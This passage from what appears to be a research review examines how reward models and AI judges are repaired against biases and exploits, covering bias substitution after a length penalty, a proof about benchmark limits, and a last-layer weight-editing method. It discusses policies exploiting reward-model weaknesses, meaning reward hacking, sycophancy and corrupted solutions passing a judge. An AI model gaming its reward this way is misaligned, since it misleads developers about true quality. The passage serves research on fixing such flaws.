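Every repair that used exploits improved the ranking of solutions but worsened the Brier score, because the judge's scores rose for both correct and corrupted solutions. A system that picks the highest-scoring solution would benefit from the better ranking. A system that accepts everything above a fixed score could let through more wrong solutions, so a developer would have to choose a new cutoff.

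The new attacks used the same families of edits as the old ones, so they couldn't detect a weakness that the repair had created outside those families. The evidence for other repairs has the same gap. The attack in Adv-RM stopped working after two rounds of retraining, and a new Rainbow Teaming search still reached a 39 percent success rate after safety training, but both tests used the original kind of attack.

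### Repairs that move the problem elsewhere

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied how correcting one bias in a reward model affects others. Features that a reward model wrongly favours tend to be correlated, so when a developer stops rewarding one, training may push the policy towards another.

They demonstrated this by training a 3-billion-parameter language model with the Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues had searched for biases, and subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They tried three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs each. The average response shrank as intended, from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became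 less predictive of whether it was right.

Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they add length. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the shortening itself, which the experiment can't separate from the rise in confidence. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage.

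Lamparth and colleagues classify repairs by what happens to a policy trained on the repaired reward:

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature shifts | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

They then prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish among successful repair, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy and every standard reward model benchmark they examined, and it holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each response in the set.

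The reason is that the outcome also depends on the policy that training starts from. With the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ideal result of training on a reward $R$ is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses, each with a variance of 1, that the reward is simply minus the length, and that $\beta$ is 1. Training then lowers the average length by 1. If long responses tend to be hesitant, with a covariance of −0.5, average confidence rises by 0.5. If long responses tend to be confident, with a covariance of 0.5, it falls by 0.5. The reward is identical in both cases, so any benchmark of fixed responses would rate it the same.

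A developer can tell the outcomes apart by optimizing against the repaired reward and examining the result. Lamparth and colleagues recommend short training runs or best-of-N selection, with at least two starting policies from different model families. The developer should measure true quality and also track length, confidence and agreement with the user. This only rules out substitution among the features the developer measured.

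None of the 30 published repair methods surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved true quality after optimization but did not report the other features, and the remaining 13 did not measure true quality after optimization.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models now gave higher rewards to shorter ones, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias. With one model, best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points. The method of Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction from the reward model's internal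 representation, did better and still raised true quality with four of the five models.

Bias substitution can leave a repaired judge with a new weakness in a feature that the map of exploits doesn't include. A second search on the same grid can confirm that the old weaknesses are gone, but it would never reveal the new one.

### Editing the last layer of a reward model

*BiasReducer* acts on a list of biases by editing the weights $w$ of a reward model's last layer instead of retraining the model. That layer computes the score $w\cdot h+b$ from an internal representation $h$.

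It first learns to recognize a fixed list of attributes in the representation, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, agreement with the user and emoji. For this, it uses natural differences between responses and rewrites that deliberately change one attribute. It then finds the direction $C$ in which the representation varies with an attribute, and removes part of the weights along it:

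$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

With $\lambda=1$, that direction has no effect on the output of the edited weights. The method chooses the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how closely the scores follow them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines the edits for the top few. This step needs only responses and their scores, and 200 examples usually led to the same choice as the full dataset.

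On three benchmarks of misleading style, the edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, compared with 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 for the better of two methods that retrain the model. However, retraining beat the edits for two of the five reward models on the third benchmark. The largest gain was from 32.8 to 50.8 percent, on pairs in which style favours the worse response, so the edited models were still wrong about half of the time.

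Two policies were then trained on one of the reward models, one with the edits and one without. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their responses. Lower scores are better for verbosity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

| Policy | Reward | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
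| | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training with the edits produced shorter, less sycophantic responses with no clear loss of quality. This is close to the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for, since it comes from trained policies of two model families and tracks more than one feature. However, it does not include stated confidence, which rose in their own experiment, and the quality ratings come from a single AI judge.

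The method can only correct attributes on its list. It would not correct a preference for triple spaces or invented quotations until a search had found the bias and a developer had added it to the list. It also requires a judge whose last layer produces the score directly, so it can't repair an LLM judge that generates its verdict as text.
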